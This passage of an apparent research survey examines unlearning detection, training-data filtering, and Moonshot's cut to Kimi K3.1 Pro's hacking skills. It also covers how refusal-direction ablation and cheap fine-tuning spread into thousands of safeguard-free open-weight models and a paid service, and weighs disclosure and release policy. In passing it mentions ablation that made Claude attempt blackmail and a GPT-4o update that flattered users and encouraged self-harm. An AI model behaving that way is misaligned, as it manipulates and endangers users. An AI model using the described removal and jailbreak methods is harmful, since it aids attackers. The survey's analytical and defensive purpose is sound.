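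Because a full set of attacks is slow to run, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, look for suppressed knowledge in the internal vectors directly. They run the model on a question about a subject, then on the same question with the identifying names replaced, and subtract:

d = h(question) − h(question with names replaced).

The subtraction cancels most of what the two versions share, such as grammar. If the model knows the subject, the differences from many questions should point in similar directions. If it doesn't, they should scatter. The researchers average the differences within ten batches of questions, scale each average to length 1 and measure

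scatter = average squared distance between the directions = 2 − 2 × (average cosine).

An average cosine of 0.9 gives a scatter of 0.2, and an average cosine of 0.3 gives 1.4.

In ten models, questions about Harry Potter produced much less scatter than questions about authors invented for a benchmark, with an average gap of 1.2. All nine of the team's measures separated the two groups on average, although two were less consistent across models. Some of the gap may arise because the Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world and the others concern several invented people, so the directions for the invented people might differ more even in a model that knew them all. The researchers chose the layer that separated the groups best, but they report that a fixed depth of 80% worked about as well.

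Peleg and colleagues then applied five unlearning methods to three models and checked whether scatter predicted how much an attack could recover. When the attacker put examples in the prompt, more scatter went with less recovery, with a rank correlation of −0.51. For activation steering, a related measure of scatter gave +0.48, so models with more scattered vectors tended to be easier to attack. They suggest that examples in a prompt need one coherent direction, while steering benefits from having many, but they have not tested this. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in rank, and an auditor who doesn't know which attack to expect couldn't tell whether high scatter makes a model more or less resistant.

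Unlike the ablation test, the method needs no original model for comparison. This is a large practical advantage, because the method could be used on a downloaded model with an unknown history. So far, researchers have tried it on knowledge of Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare, but apparently not on hazardous biology.

Such detectors also can't be checked against a firm standard. Peleg and colleagues used invented authors because no model could have learned about them. For a real subject, only a model whose training text excluded it from the start is certain to lack knowledge of it, and the researchers considered training one too expensive.

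## Models that never learned the dangerous material

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered hazardous biology out of the training text, so their models lacked that knowledge from the start. They then attacked the trained models with methods that defeat unlearning.

### Filtering the training text

The researchers had a language model list key terms from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. They flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms, which came to 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training. A small classifier could then select which flagged documents to remove. Running it took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

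The strong version of the filter removed every flagged document without using the classifier. The weak version used the classifier only in a shorter final phase of training on selected text, where it reduced the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. Each filtered model, like the unfiltered model used for comparison, had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. None had safety training, so refusals could not explain a low score.

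The search terms came from WMDP, the same benchmark the team later used to test and attack the models, so the filter may work less well on hazards that WMDP doesn't cover.

### A test that rewards guessing

The unfiltered model scored about 50% on WMDP's biology questions. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know, it knew a third of the answers. But O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46%. If the model fell back on that rule, the share it knew, k, would be much smaller:

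0.50 = k + 0.46(1 − k), so k = 0.07.

The same flaw affects the unlearning experiments. Zephyr-7B's score of 64.4% would mean that it had the knowledge to answer about a third of the questions instead of half, and some of the points regained after an attack may have come from skill at multiple choice.

The team therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a harder test of 1,076 questions that never shows the options together. It scores each possible answer separately, by the probability the model assigns to its wording, adjusted for length. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test. On the multiple-choice test, they revealed less than the unfiltered model but more than models protected by circuit breaking.

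### Ten thousand updates

In the longest attack, O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on the whole forget set twice, about 305 million tokens in roughly 10,000 updates. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout. The researchers say that earlier protections, which developers add after training, withstand at most several hundred updates.

This attack both elicits knowledge and teaches it, because the forget set contains the facts that the filter removed. Training on Wikipedia articles is a better test of whether a model already had the knowledge, since the articles contain little hazardous biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working after that training, so the knowledge it suppressed must still have been in the models. The filtered models' scores did not change.

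Ten thousand updates is still not very many. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and someone with that hardware can run it for longer. The researchers expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing time, and note that WMDP cost over $200,000 to make. But that sum includes writing the test questions, so an attacker might need to spend much less.

### Gains that are not recovered knowledge

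One attack on the filtered models resembled activation steering. The researchers searched for changes to the vectors at five layers that would make a model answer 32 sample questions correctly, then applied the same changes to new questions. The changes worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice test but failed on the test that hides the options. The researchers suspect that the changes gave the models general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

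A failed experiment supports that suspicion. The team had another language model rewrite the hazardous papers with false content, hoping that training on false biology would make the true facts harder to learn. Instead, this training often raised the filtered models' scores. The models were unlikely to have learned correct answers from false papers, so they had probably become better at using cues in the questions.

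An auditor who saw either rise in a model of unknown history might have reported hidden knowledge. A filtered model can serve as a control for this mistake. Suppose researchers start with an unfiltered model, make a copy that has unlearned the subject, and train a filtered model of the same design. They apply the same tool to the last two and calculate

recovered knowledge ≈ gain in the unlearned model − gain in the filtered model.

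If ablation raises the unlearned model's score from 28% to 55% and the filtered model's from 28% to 35%, the estimated recovery of suppressed knowledge is 27 − 7 = 20 points. This assumes that the tool improves guessing equally in both models, so questions that are hard to guess are safer.

Researchers could make the comparison with each of the four tools, but they would need to match the measurement to the claim being tested. With the logit lens, they would count how often the correct answer becomes readable at a layer chosen in advance. With layer contrast, they would check whether the correct word gains probability between layers more often than plausible wrong ones. With steering and directional ablation, they would check whether the model's answers are correct. If both models had been trained to refuse, ablating the refusal direction could make both of them answer, but only the unlearned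 one should get the facts right. O'Brien and colleagues released their models partly so that interpretability researchers could study how a lack of knowledge shows up inside a network.

### Why a failed search is weak evidence

Most models that an auditor examines have no matching version trained with the dangerous material filtered out, so the auditor's only evidence may be that a tool found nothing. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the tool misses knowledge that the model has.

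Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a model has suppressed a subject or never learned it. The tool fails on 30% of models with suppressed knowledge and always finds nothing when the knowledge is absent. After one failure,

P(suppressed) = (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 23%.

A second tool with the same miss rate would bring this down to 8%, but only if its failures were independent of the first tool's. Che and colleagues found that different attacks tend to exploit related weaknesses, so the failures often won't be independent. The miss rate is also a guess for any new kind of suppression. For example, the unlearning method that used a truthfulness direction hid knowledge from the logit lens and light fine-tuning but not from ablation.

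O'Brien and colleagues accept the same limit on their own results, since a stronger attack might extract more knowledge from their models. Their argument that the knowledge is absent rests largely on knowing what the models were trained on, which an outside auditor seldom knows. Several leading developers had said by 2025 that they filter harmful text from training data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

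### Facts supplied in the prompt

A model can still use a fact it never learned if someone provides it. The team wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of hazardous biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well. They lacked particular facts but could still read and reason about biology.

Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, so it complements filtering. Models with both protections were also more resistant than models with only one to worked examples in the prompt and changes to their internal vectors. But none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract.

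How much this matters depends on what the model adds beyond the papers themselves. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right paper could read it without the model. That is less reassuring if the model can combine many papers or explain them to a novice, and the experiment tested neither. The same property could be useful in a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer could give vetted scientists a database of sensitive papers and withhold it from everyone else.

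### What a filter costs

O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge. They also tested high-school and college biology, but left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlap with WMDP. Those are the areas where a doctor or vaccine researcher would be most likely to notice a loss.

The filter removed a lot of harmless text. In the final phase of training, the classifier found 47% of the documents flagged by the keyword list to be harmless, but the strong version of the filter discarded them anyway. A keyword list will also miss documents that discuss the same subject in other terms or another language. A developer who discovers after training that the filter missed such documents has to retrain the model or use unlearning.

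Filtering also seems to work better for some targets than others. Lee and colleagues (2025) got similar results to O'Brien's team by training small models (up to 500 million parameters) to imitate another model on curated text. But when Maini and colleagues (2025) filtered out toxic and harmful text, their safety-trained models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested variants of one of those filtered models and found that they didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better either. They suggest that precise facts come from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime can arise without depending on any particular document. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in their models, filters and attacks.

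### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the skill of hacking

Hacking draws on specialised facts, but also on ordinary programming, which no developer of a coding model wants to remove. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, ran into this problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model of about 3 trillion parameters announced in October 2026. The model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as its later training grew. The company's explanation, as summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), is that the general text used midway through training contained security material, and that the reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, included security tasks.

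Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would extend the limits of what any model can do in a cyberattack. Moonshot then ran its own test, in which a model has to write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in real software. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores in the second column below.

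| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks failed | Implied success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% | 66.7% | 13% |
| K3.1 Pro, security data removed | 81.0% | 19.0% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 14.3% | 48% |
| K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% | 9.5% | 54% |

A task counts as solved if the model succeeds within three attempts, which makes the effect of the removal look smaller than it was. The last column assumes that this rule applied to every model, that all tasks are equally hard and that attempts are independent, so that

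tasks solved = 1 − (1 − success per attempt)³.

These figures are only a rough guide because real tasks vary in difficulty. They suggest that the removal cut single-attempt success by about a fifth. It also doubled the share of tasks the model failed. The released model still kept 83% of the improvement over K3 by the published scores, or about 72% by the per-attempt estimate.

Maier takes the result as evidence that offensive ability emerges from general training, and adds that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack. That second claim is hard to reconcile with the security tasks in the reinforcement learning. The 81% result is better evidence that offensive ability emerges from general training, because the model reached it without those tasks.

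But the experiment doesn't show that general skill alone was enough. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, which suggests that the company did not repeat K3's original pretraining on filtered text. K3 may already have known much about software flaws but lacked the patience or planning to exploit them. In that case, the later training brought out existing knowledge, and filtering its data did not test what a model could do without that knowledge. The filter may also have missed some security material. To separate these explanations, Moonshot would have to train a model from scratch on filtered text, as O'Brien and colleagues did, at far greater cost.

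K3's test results suggest that hacking ability does not always keep pace with general ability. British and American government institutes tested the model in July 2026. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top US models. According to NIST, the American standards agency, the testers had switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives one possible explanation, which depends on an American official's allegation that Moonshot trained K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic blocks advanced requests about cyberattacks, so such outputs would contain little about them. If that is right, K3's training data had been filtered by accident, and the effect of the filtering did not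 last through another round of general training.

Moonshot has since published the weights (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Outsiders can now measure how well the released model hacks, but to repeat the comparison they would also need the version that kept the security data. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), an early outside test, measured refusals rather than hacking ability. It found that the model refuses almost all direct requests for help with attacks, but that its refusals are easy to bypass. The 81% is therefore a better guide than the refusal rate to what someone could do with the downloaded model.

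## How refusal removal spread from a paper to a market

Once Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it could no longer stop anyone from removing the model's refusals. Since 2024, people have had an especially cheap way to do this to any open-weight model, by removing its refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues first described the method in a blog post with a working demonstration in April 2024, and published their paper that June. By the end of August 2026, a Californian start-up was selling access to a leading Chinese model it had altered this way.

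### What the researchers said about risk

In the post, Arditi and colleagues wrote that they did not believe the method introduced new risks, because it was already widely known that fine-tuning could cheaply remove a model's safeguards. They saw the result mainly as a test of whether interpretability researchers could use their knowledge of a model's internals to change its behaviour in a realistic task. In the comments, a team member added that robust refusals would matter once models could help terrorists make better biological weapons, but that current models probably could not.

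Fine-tuning can remove most of a model's refusals with little money or data. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes one team that used it to strip most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. Another team needed only 100 examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card to make Llama 2 answer nearly everything it had refused.

But fine-tuning can take skill even when it costs little, because it requires a training run and suitable example answers, while ablation requires neither. One reader of the post pointed out that people had greeted an altered Llama 3 as something new and effective, which would be odd if they already had an equally good method.

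### How many altered models there are

Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish model weights, hosts many of the altered models. In July 2026 it had more than 6,500 models with tags indicating removed safeguards, according to Stokel-Walker's article for the news site Transformer, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026). WYSU's radio report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) counts over 6,000 abliterated models alone in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

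Researchers have made more careful counts. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) traced how models on the site derive from one another and found 11,598 without effective safeguards. That total includes some models that never had safeguards, and about three quarters of the 11,598 are compressed copies. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts original altered models separately from copies.

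| Source | Period | Items counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | To March 2025 | Models without effective safeguards, with copies | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | To autumn 2025 | Model pages found with keywords such as "uncensored" | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Original altered models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Originals, copies, merged models and harmful training sets | 12,360 |
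| WYSU | May 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged as having safeguards removed | Over 6,500 |

The Transformer figure is plausible, but it depends on the tags developers choose. It is about half the total that 10a Labs found four months earlier with a broader search, and almost twice the number of original altered models in that search. The 10a Labs figures are rough too, because a language model sorted the search results and no person checked the sorting.

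The labels seem to reflect a real difference in behavior. The 20 altered models that Sokhansanj tested complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unaltered models.

### Fine-tuning first, then automation

People were publishing altered models well before the refusal direction became known. Lin and colleagues found that the number of new models without safeguards rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Even by the end of that period, developers had made fewer of the models by ablation (548) than by training or fine-tuning (1,620).

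The two methods also worked about equally well. Lin and colleagues tested 12 models of each kind, along with the models they were made from, on 55 harmful prompts. Training or fine-tuning raised the response rate from 21% to 78%, and ablation raised it from 13% to 68%, gains of 57 and 56 percentage points. The researchers only searched the replies for refusal phrases, but that weakness applied equally to both methods.

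Ablation became much more popular after a developer released a tool in late 2025 that automates the whole procedure. According to 10a Labs, developers published about 89 original altered models a month in the 22 months before the tool's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. By early 2026, developers were using the tool to make 54% of new altered models. The number of people or groups producing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

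The tool accounts for only part of the increase. In November 2025, its first month, it produced 132 new models, or 55.5% of the total. Other methods produced about 106, which is more than the earlier average of 89.

On GitHub, a site for sharing code, 10a Labs found 1,643 programs that use these models. New ones rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began months before the automated tool appeared, so a larger supply of models does not explain it. Compressed copies were becoming easier to install at the time, and that seems to have mattered more to people who build applications.

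### What the host allows

According to Stokel-Walker, Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model with its refusals removed was not necessarily designed for any of these purposes, so the policy leaves the status of most altered models unclear.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The developer who altered it had given it a name that advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Hugging Face left up that developer's other altered models, including another version of GLM-5.3, as well as models that other developers marketed for attacks. It did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference in treatment. Lin and colleagues had found earlier that the site acted only when users reported a model, and that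 only 16.5% of the models they identified carried a content warning.

Removing a single model has little effect once others have copied it. In the 10a Labs data, originals had an average of 2.4 compressed copies each, mostly made by other people. One account that had published 936 copies later disappeared from the site, but other copies of those models still exist elsewhere.

Three accounts made 52% of all the compressed copies, so a host could reduce the supply more by dealing with them than by pursuing a thousand producers, most of whom published only one model. This would also affect harmless work, because altered models are only about 6% of what one of the three accounts publishes.

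### Selling access to an altered model

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and at first made it available only to selected partners, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). On 31 August, a start-up in Palo Alto launched a version with the refusals removed (Wright, *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, Gizmodo, 2 September 2026). Customers send requests to the start-up's servers, so they need neither the hardware to run such a large model nor the skill to alter it.

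The company sells mainly to security testers. Pixel Magazine's *Startup vende modelos de IA “desguardados” como serviço pronto a usar* (2026) lists teams that attack systems to find weaknesses, malware analysts, and firms that test AI agents for banks and other large organisations. The argument is that these people need to know what an attacker could do with a model, which they cannot learn from one that refuses. Many also have a genuine complaint about mainstream products. Wright notes that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, customers complained that it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology.

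The developer of the automated tool made a more political argument in an interview for the WYSU report. He objected to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable, and warned that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

Critics object most strongly to the lack of oversight. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called it alarming that US companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. Wright reports that no federal policy required developers to build particular safeguards into their models. In August, the government had introduced a voluntary safety check for new models but exempted open-source ones.

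A spokesperson for the start-up told Wright that its models will not write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. So the company accepts that a model should refuse some requests, but disagrees with its critics about which ones.

A company that runs a model for its customers could also check who they are and look for signs of an attack. But when the start-up launched a cheaper altered model in October, it advertised that it kept no inputs or outputs, as Wright's follow-up that month shows. This protects confidential security work but makes abuse hard to investigate. Wright also cites a test by TechCrunch, a technology news site, in which the service agreed to write code for stealing passwords and to help with growing a dangerous pathogen. Wright does not say whether anyone checked that the answers were correct.

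Anthropic made its own ablated version of GLM-5.3 to measure the effect. *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) reports that the original model scored about 90% on each of three standard refusal tests. The ablated version scored 3%, 2% and 12%, with no significant loss of general capability.

Yet the original model's safeguards were already weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, so the start-up's customers are mostly paying for convenience. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and has a commercial interest in the comparison, but their results agree with what others have found in older open models.

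The more important change since 2024 is that models have become more capable. Stokel-Walker reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. Fasano and colleagues add that defenders can use the same ability to secure their systems. In 2024, removing refusals mostly gave access to a mediocre chatbot, so it was easier than it is now to argue that removal posed little new risk.

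### Evidence of misuse

Counting altered models is much easier than finding out how people use them, because most run on private computers where nobody else sees the requests. Wright reports that Anthropic, which can monitor its own service, detected several attempts over eight months to use Claude to develop biological weapons or software for conventional weapons. No one can produce a similar report about downloaded models, so the shortage of confirmed cases is weak evidence that misuse is rare.

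Most of the available evidence is anecdotal. The WYSU report mentions someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack with explosives. The claim is unverified and doesn't include how the model was altered. The report also mentions a crime forum user who recommended the automated tool to someone planning scam calls, but that person may never have used it.

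In a more systematic search, Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about models without safeguards on three underground forums, where the main uses were erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. They also identified 52 websites that ran on such models. This is good evidence of a criminal market, but it covers models altered by every method and gives little information about how much harm anyone did with them.

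10a Labs classed 411 of its 1,643 programs (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. The classification is based on what a program is for, so even a malicious program may have no users. The programs averaged about seven stars each on GitHub, where users star projects they like or want to find again, so most probably attracted little interest.

Criminals can also use chatbots that don't rely on abliteration. GPT-J, reportedly one of the first models to power criminal chatbots, dates from before the refusal direction was known, and Lin and colleagues list it among the earliest models without safeguards. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd, 2026) describes a subscription chatbot marketed to criminals that resold jailbroken access to Grok, a closed model. None of these reports traces a completed attack to an abliterated model.

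### What publication changed

Many altered models would have been available even without the paper. Fine-tuning was already cheap and about as effective as the paper's method, and the number of new altered models was growing quickly a year before the first public description of that method. The paper therefore probably added little to what a skilled and determined attacker could do.

The paper made more difference to people with less skill, though mostly through the automated tool, which appeared 19 months later. It is debatable how much of that effect is due to the paper. The tool depends on the published method, but other researchers had already weakened refusal by changing a model's internal vectors, and someone else might well have found the paper's more effective version. A developer could also have automated fine-tuning instead. Counting altered models cannot settle this, because nobody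 can observe how many there would have been if Arditi and colleagues had kept the result private.

The paper also gave defenders a specific weakness to repair, and the best of the defences described earlier greatly reduced the effect of ablation in tests. Auditors can now use ablation to estimate how a model would behave without its refusals, and researchers have used it to recover censored facts.

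So far, these defences seem to have done little for the models that people download. GLM-5.3 came out more than two years after the paper, and the published method still removed almost all its refusals. Its developer either did not use a defence against ablation or used one that failed. The audits may be more useful, because they give a developer good reason not to rely on refusals when deciding whether to release a model's weights.

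Arditi told Stokel-Walker about feeling "a bit torn" over the spread of altered models. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of Stokel-Walker's article, reports that Arditi favours a middle course between models that only their developers control and models with almost no restrictions. Users could then adapt a model without removing all its safeguards. In the same summary, Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, says that the benefits of models without safeguards do not justify the risks, and that nobody can take a model back once it is public.

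## How this research should be published and used

Most proposals for handling this research assume that someone can fix a model after a flaw becomes known. A company can do that with a model on its own servers, but not with one that people have already downloaded. Each proposal therefore needs a separate check for open-weight models, which most of the tools also work best on.

### What researchers released

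Some teams published everything they had, and others published little more than averages.

| Work | Released | Most sensitive part of the release |
|---|---|---|
| Casademunt and colleagues, on censored Chinese models | All prompts, code and transcripts | Ways to draw out political facts that are public elsewhere |
| Arditi and colleagues, on the refusal direction | The method, with a working demonstration | A cheap way to remove refusals from open-weight models |
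| O'Brien and colleagues, on filtered training data | Trained models | Very little, since the filtered models lack the hazardous facts |
| *DANGERLENS*, on dangerous words behind refusals | Aggregate results and short excerpts | A few words from harmful answers |
| Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3 | Refusal scores for its own ablated copy | Confirmation that ablation works on a strong current model |

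Casademunt and colleagues could release their transcripts because the recovered facts are harmless. *DANGERLENS* trained models on harmful answers, so it keeps the full answers, the prompts and the lists of recovered words under controlled access. Its ethics statement also recommends access controls, logging and institutional review for anyone who handles such models. The paper suggests that releases prioritize evaluation code, summary tables and records of where the data came from.

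Withholding the lists is cautious, but it means nobody outside the team can check which words the automated judge counted as dangerous. Readers also can't check a compliance rate if a study doesn't publish the answers behind it. For example, a search for stock refusal phrases can miss most refusals, and readers can discover this only by looking at the answers. A sensible compromise is to show the lists and answers to independent reviewers who agree to keep them confidential.

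The protection secrecy gives depends on what a researcher withholds. Directional ablation is a single subtraction, so a competent programmer who knows the formula hardly needs the original code. A set of harmful training examples is more useful to an attacker, since a few hundred can be enough to undo safety training. Altered weights and automated tools save an attacker the most work, and the number of altered models rose sharply after one such tool appeared. Researchers have a good case for publishing formulas and aggregate results while withholding ready-made tools, altered models and harmful training sets.

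Researchers can avoid much of the problem by testing their tools on harmless knowledge, such as planted secrets, censored history or mathematics questions that a model has learned to refuse. The answers are known, and a team can publish every transcript. Harmless data also keeps the people who check it from having to read disturbing material. Two workers on *DANGERLENS* had to read requests about violence, self-harm and sexual exploitation, though they could take breaks or skip items. But a method tested only on harmless data can still be harmful. Ablating a direction found from harmful requests lifted some political censorship, and a method developed on political censorship might also work on other refusals.

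### The debate about publishing interpretability research

Much of the public debate on this question dates from 2023 and concerns a different danger, that a better understanding of AI systems could show people how to build more powerful ones. Nate Soares made this argument in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He expected that if researchers ever learned enough to make a real difference to safety, they would find serious capability improvements first. He argued that they should then stop publishing and share their findings within a network of people from different organisations who promise not to use them to make AI more powerful.

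Soares did not want the field to become secretive immediately. He thought it was still far from such insights and needed to grow, and that secrecy would slow its growth. He also thought it much more important to stop people from publishing work that directly makes AI more capable.

A reply to Soares makes the best case for openness. The commenter compares interpretability tools to cars and software libraries, which improved because thousands of people used them, complained and made small changes. Secrecy seems to do little harm if you expect progress to come from a single great insight, but it does a lot of harm if progress comes from ordinary use. The commenter would accept AI being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. Another commenter is more pessimistic than Soares and argues that the ability to steer a powerful system is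 itself a powerful capability, so safety research cannot avoid producing it.

Others borrowed the idea of a defender's advantage from biosecurity. Better ventilation protects people from infection and barely helps attackers, while research on making viruses more dangerous helps attackers more than defenders. On this view, most interpretability research resembles ventilation, because understanding a model helps people check it more than it helps them make it stronger.

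Nearly all of this was about how fast AI would advance. Misuse came up only in passing, and the first public description of the refusal direction came a year later. The arguments partly apply here, but later experiments suggest two corrections.

Soares wanted researchers to stop publishing openly when their work could significantly advance what AI can do. Work on the refusal direction would never have met that condition, since removing the direction does not make a model more capable. Finding it also did not require a deep understanding of the model. A rule about misuse would have to be based on what a method lets people do with existing models, even if the method makes none of them more capable.

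The defender's advantage depends on the tool and on who has the weights. Tools that only read a model help defenders more than attackers. A defender can use a probe to stop harmful answers, but an attacker who has downloaded the model can question it directly and doesn't need a list of words from its middle layers. Tools that change a model, such as ablation, help with testing when only the developer has the weights. If everyone has them, an attacker has to succeed only once and can then share the result. The two kinds of tool are also hard to keep apart. Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, a reading tool, to find directions whose removal made Claude attempt blackmail.

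More recent work deals with misuse directly. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue for openness about research methods and evaluations as well as weights. They credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. But they also point out that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

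Anthropic published the formula for the Jacobian lens, and outside attempts at replication had mixed results. Had Anthropic kept the method private, auditors might have trusted it more than they should. The case for publishing methods that read a model is therefore strong. For methods that remove safeguards, the case is still good for publishing the basic result, but much weaker for releasing a tool that anyone can run without understanding it.

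### Telling developers first

In coordinated disclosure, the usual practice in software security, a person who finds a flaw tells the company responsible, allows time for a repair and then publishes. This suits a chatbot that runs on a company's servers, because the company can retrain the model, add a filter or withdraw it. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after outsiders found that the updated model flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have reversed a release of its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in this way, because people were downloading their own copies more than three million times a month.

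*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) sets some terms for disclosure. Companies can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to the most advanced models. Companies that sign this chapter must publish a procedure for reporting flaws, and cannot use that procedure to delay publication by more than 30 business days. They may ask for longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. They also agree not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow the procedure, provided that the evaluators don't misuse user data, deliberately disrupt the service or endanger the public.

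The exception works poorly for open-weight models. A delay normally ends when the developer has repaired the flaw, but the developer can't repair copies that other people have already downloaded. If publication would increase the risk today, it may increase it just as much in a year, so the exception could justify delaying publication indefinitely. A researcher who agrees to wait should therefore settle with the developer on a publication date and on what the developer will do before then.

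After a model's weights are public, advance notice still lets companies that run the model for customers add filters, and its developer can try to protect the next version. But this may achieve little, as the refusal direction shows. Models from many developers have one, so no single developer could have fixed it. Z.ai had more than two years' notice before it released GLM-5.3, and another six weeks' notice in 2024 would probably have made no difference.

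### Releasing a model in stages or in parts

A developer can also give a few people access before publishing the weights. The *Safety & Security Chapter* lists ways to do this, including limiting access to vetted users, expanding it as evidence comes in, and keeping the weights private at first. Limited access helps only if someone uses that period to run tests that could change the developer's mind. Seventeen days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 to selected partners, a start-up was already selling a version without refusals.

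The most useful test in that period is to attack the model as an adversary would. The developer can ablate the refusal direction, fine-tune the model on a small set of harmful examples, and measure whether its answers on dangerous subjects are correct. If the answers are too accurate, the developer can still keep the weights private or train a new model on filtered data. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. The technical reports for most others left out tampering tests.

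A developer can also release only part of a model. In split deployment, some layers run on the user's computer and the rest stay on the developer's server, so the developer can monitor use. The two computers must exchange data for every token, which slows the model down. If the hidden part is small, users may be able to reconstruct it from the rest. Anyone who runs some of the layers can also read and change the residual stream there. In the unlearned RMU model, ablation in just three layers restored the full score, so a developer would need to test whether the layers it kept back could still enforce a refusal.

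Hardware locking restricts a model to approved chips, which requires special equipment and would be hard to maintain across many developers. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer run a model without decrypting it, while the developer keeps control of the inputs. According to Casper and colleagues, current systems can handle models with tens of millions of parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion, roughly a hundred thousand times as many.

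None of these methods can restrict a model that is already public, because limits added later don't affect existing copies. Developers can at least trace copies by hiding an identifying mark in the weights before release, and researchers can compare the weights of two models to infer whether one descends from the other. Both techniques would improve on counting models by their labels and could help a host find copies of a model it has removed, but they would not stop anyone from running a copy in private.

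### Access for verified users

Many questions about viruses or computer security are harmless from a researcher and worrying from someone else. A model that decides whether to answer from the text of the question alone will refuse some people with good reasons and help some with bad ones. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes checking who is asking. A classifier assigns each answer to a category such as advanced virology, and the system checks whether the user has the credentials for that category. Ordinary answers need no credentials, sensitive ones might require confirmation from a recognised research institution, and the model still refuses clearly harmful requests.

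This also addresses a weakness of refusals that the other tools don't. An attacker can split a dangerous question into several innocent technical ones that a model would answer. If they all fall under advanced virology, an unverified user gets none of the answers. However, a credential shows where someone works, not what they intend. Wybitul also acknowledges that this approach reduces privacy and disadvantages people without a suitable institution and users whom the classifier blocks by mistake.

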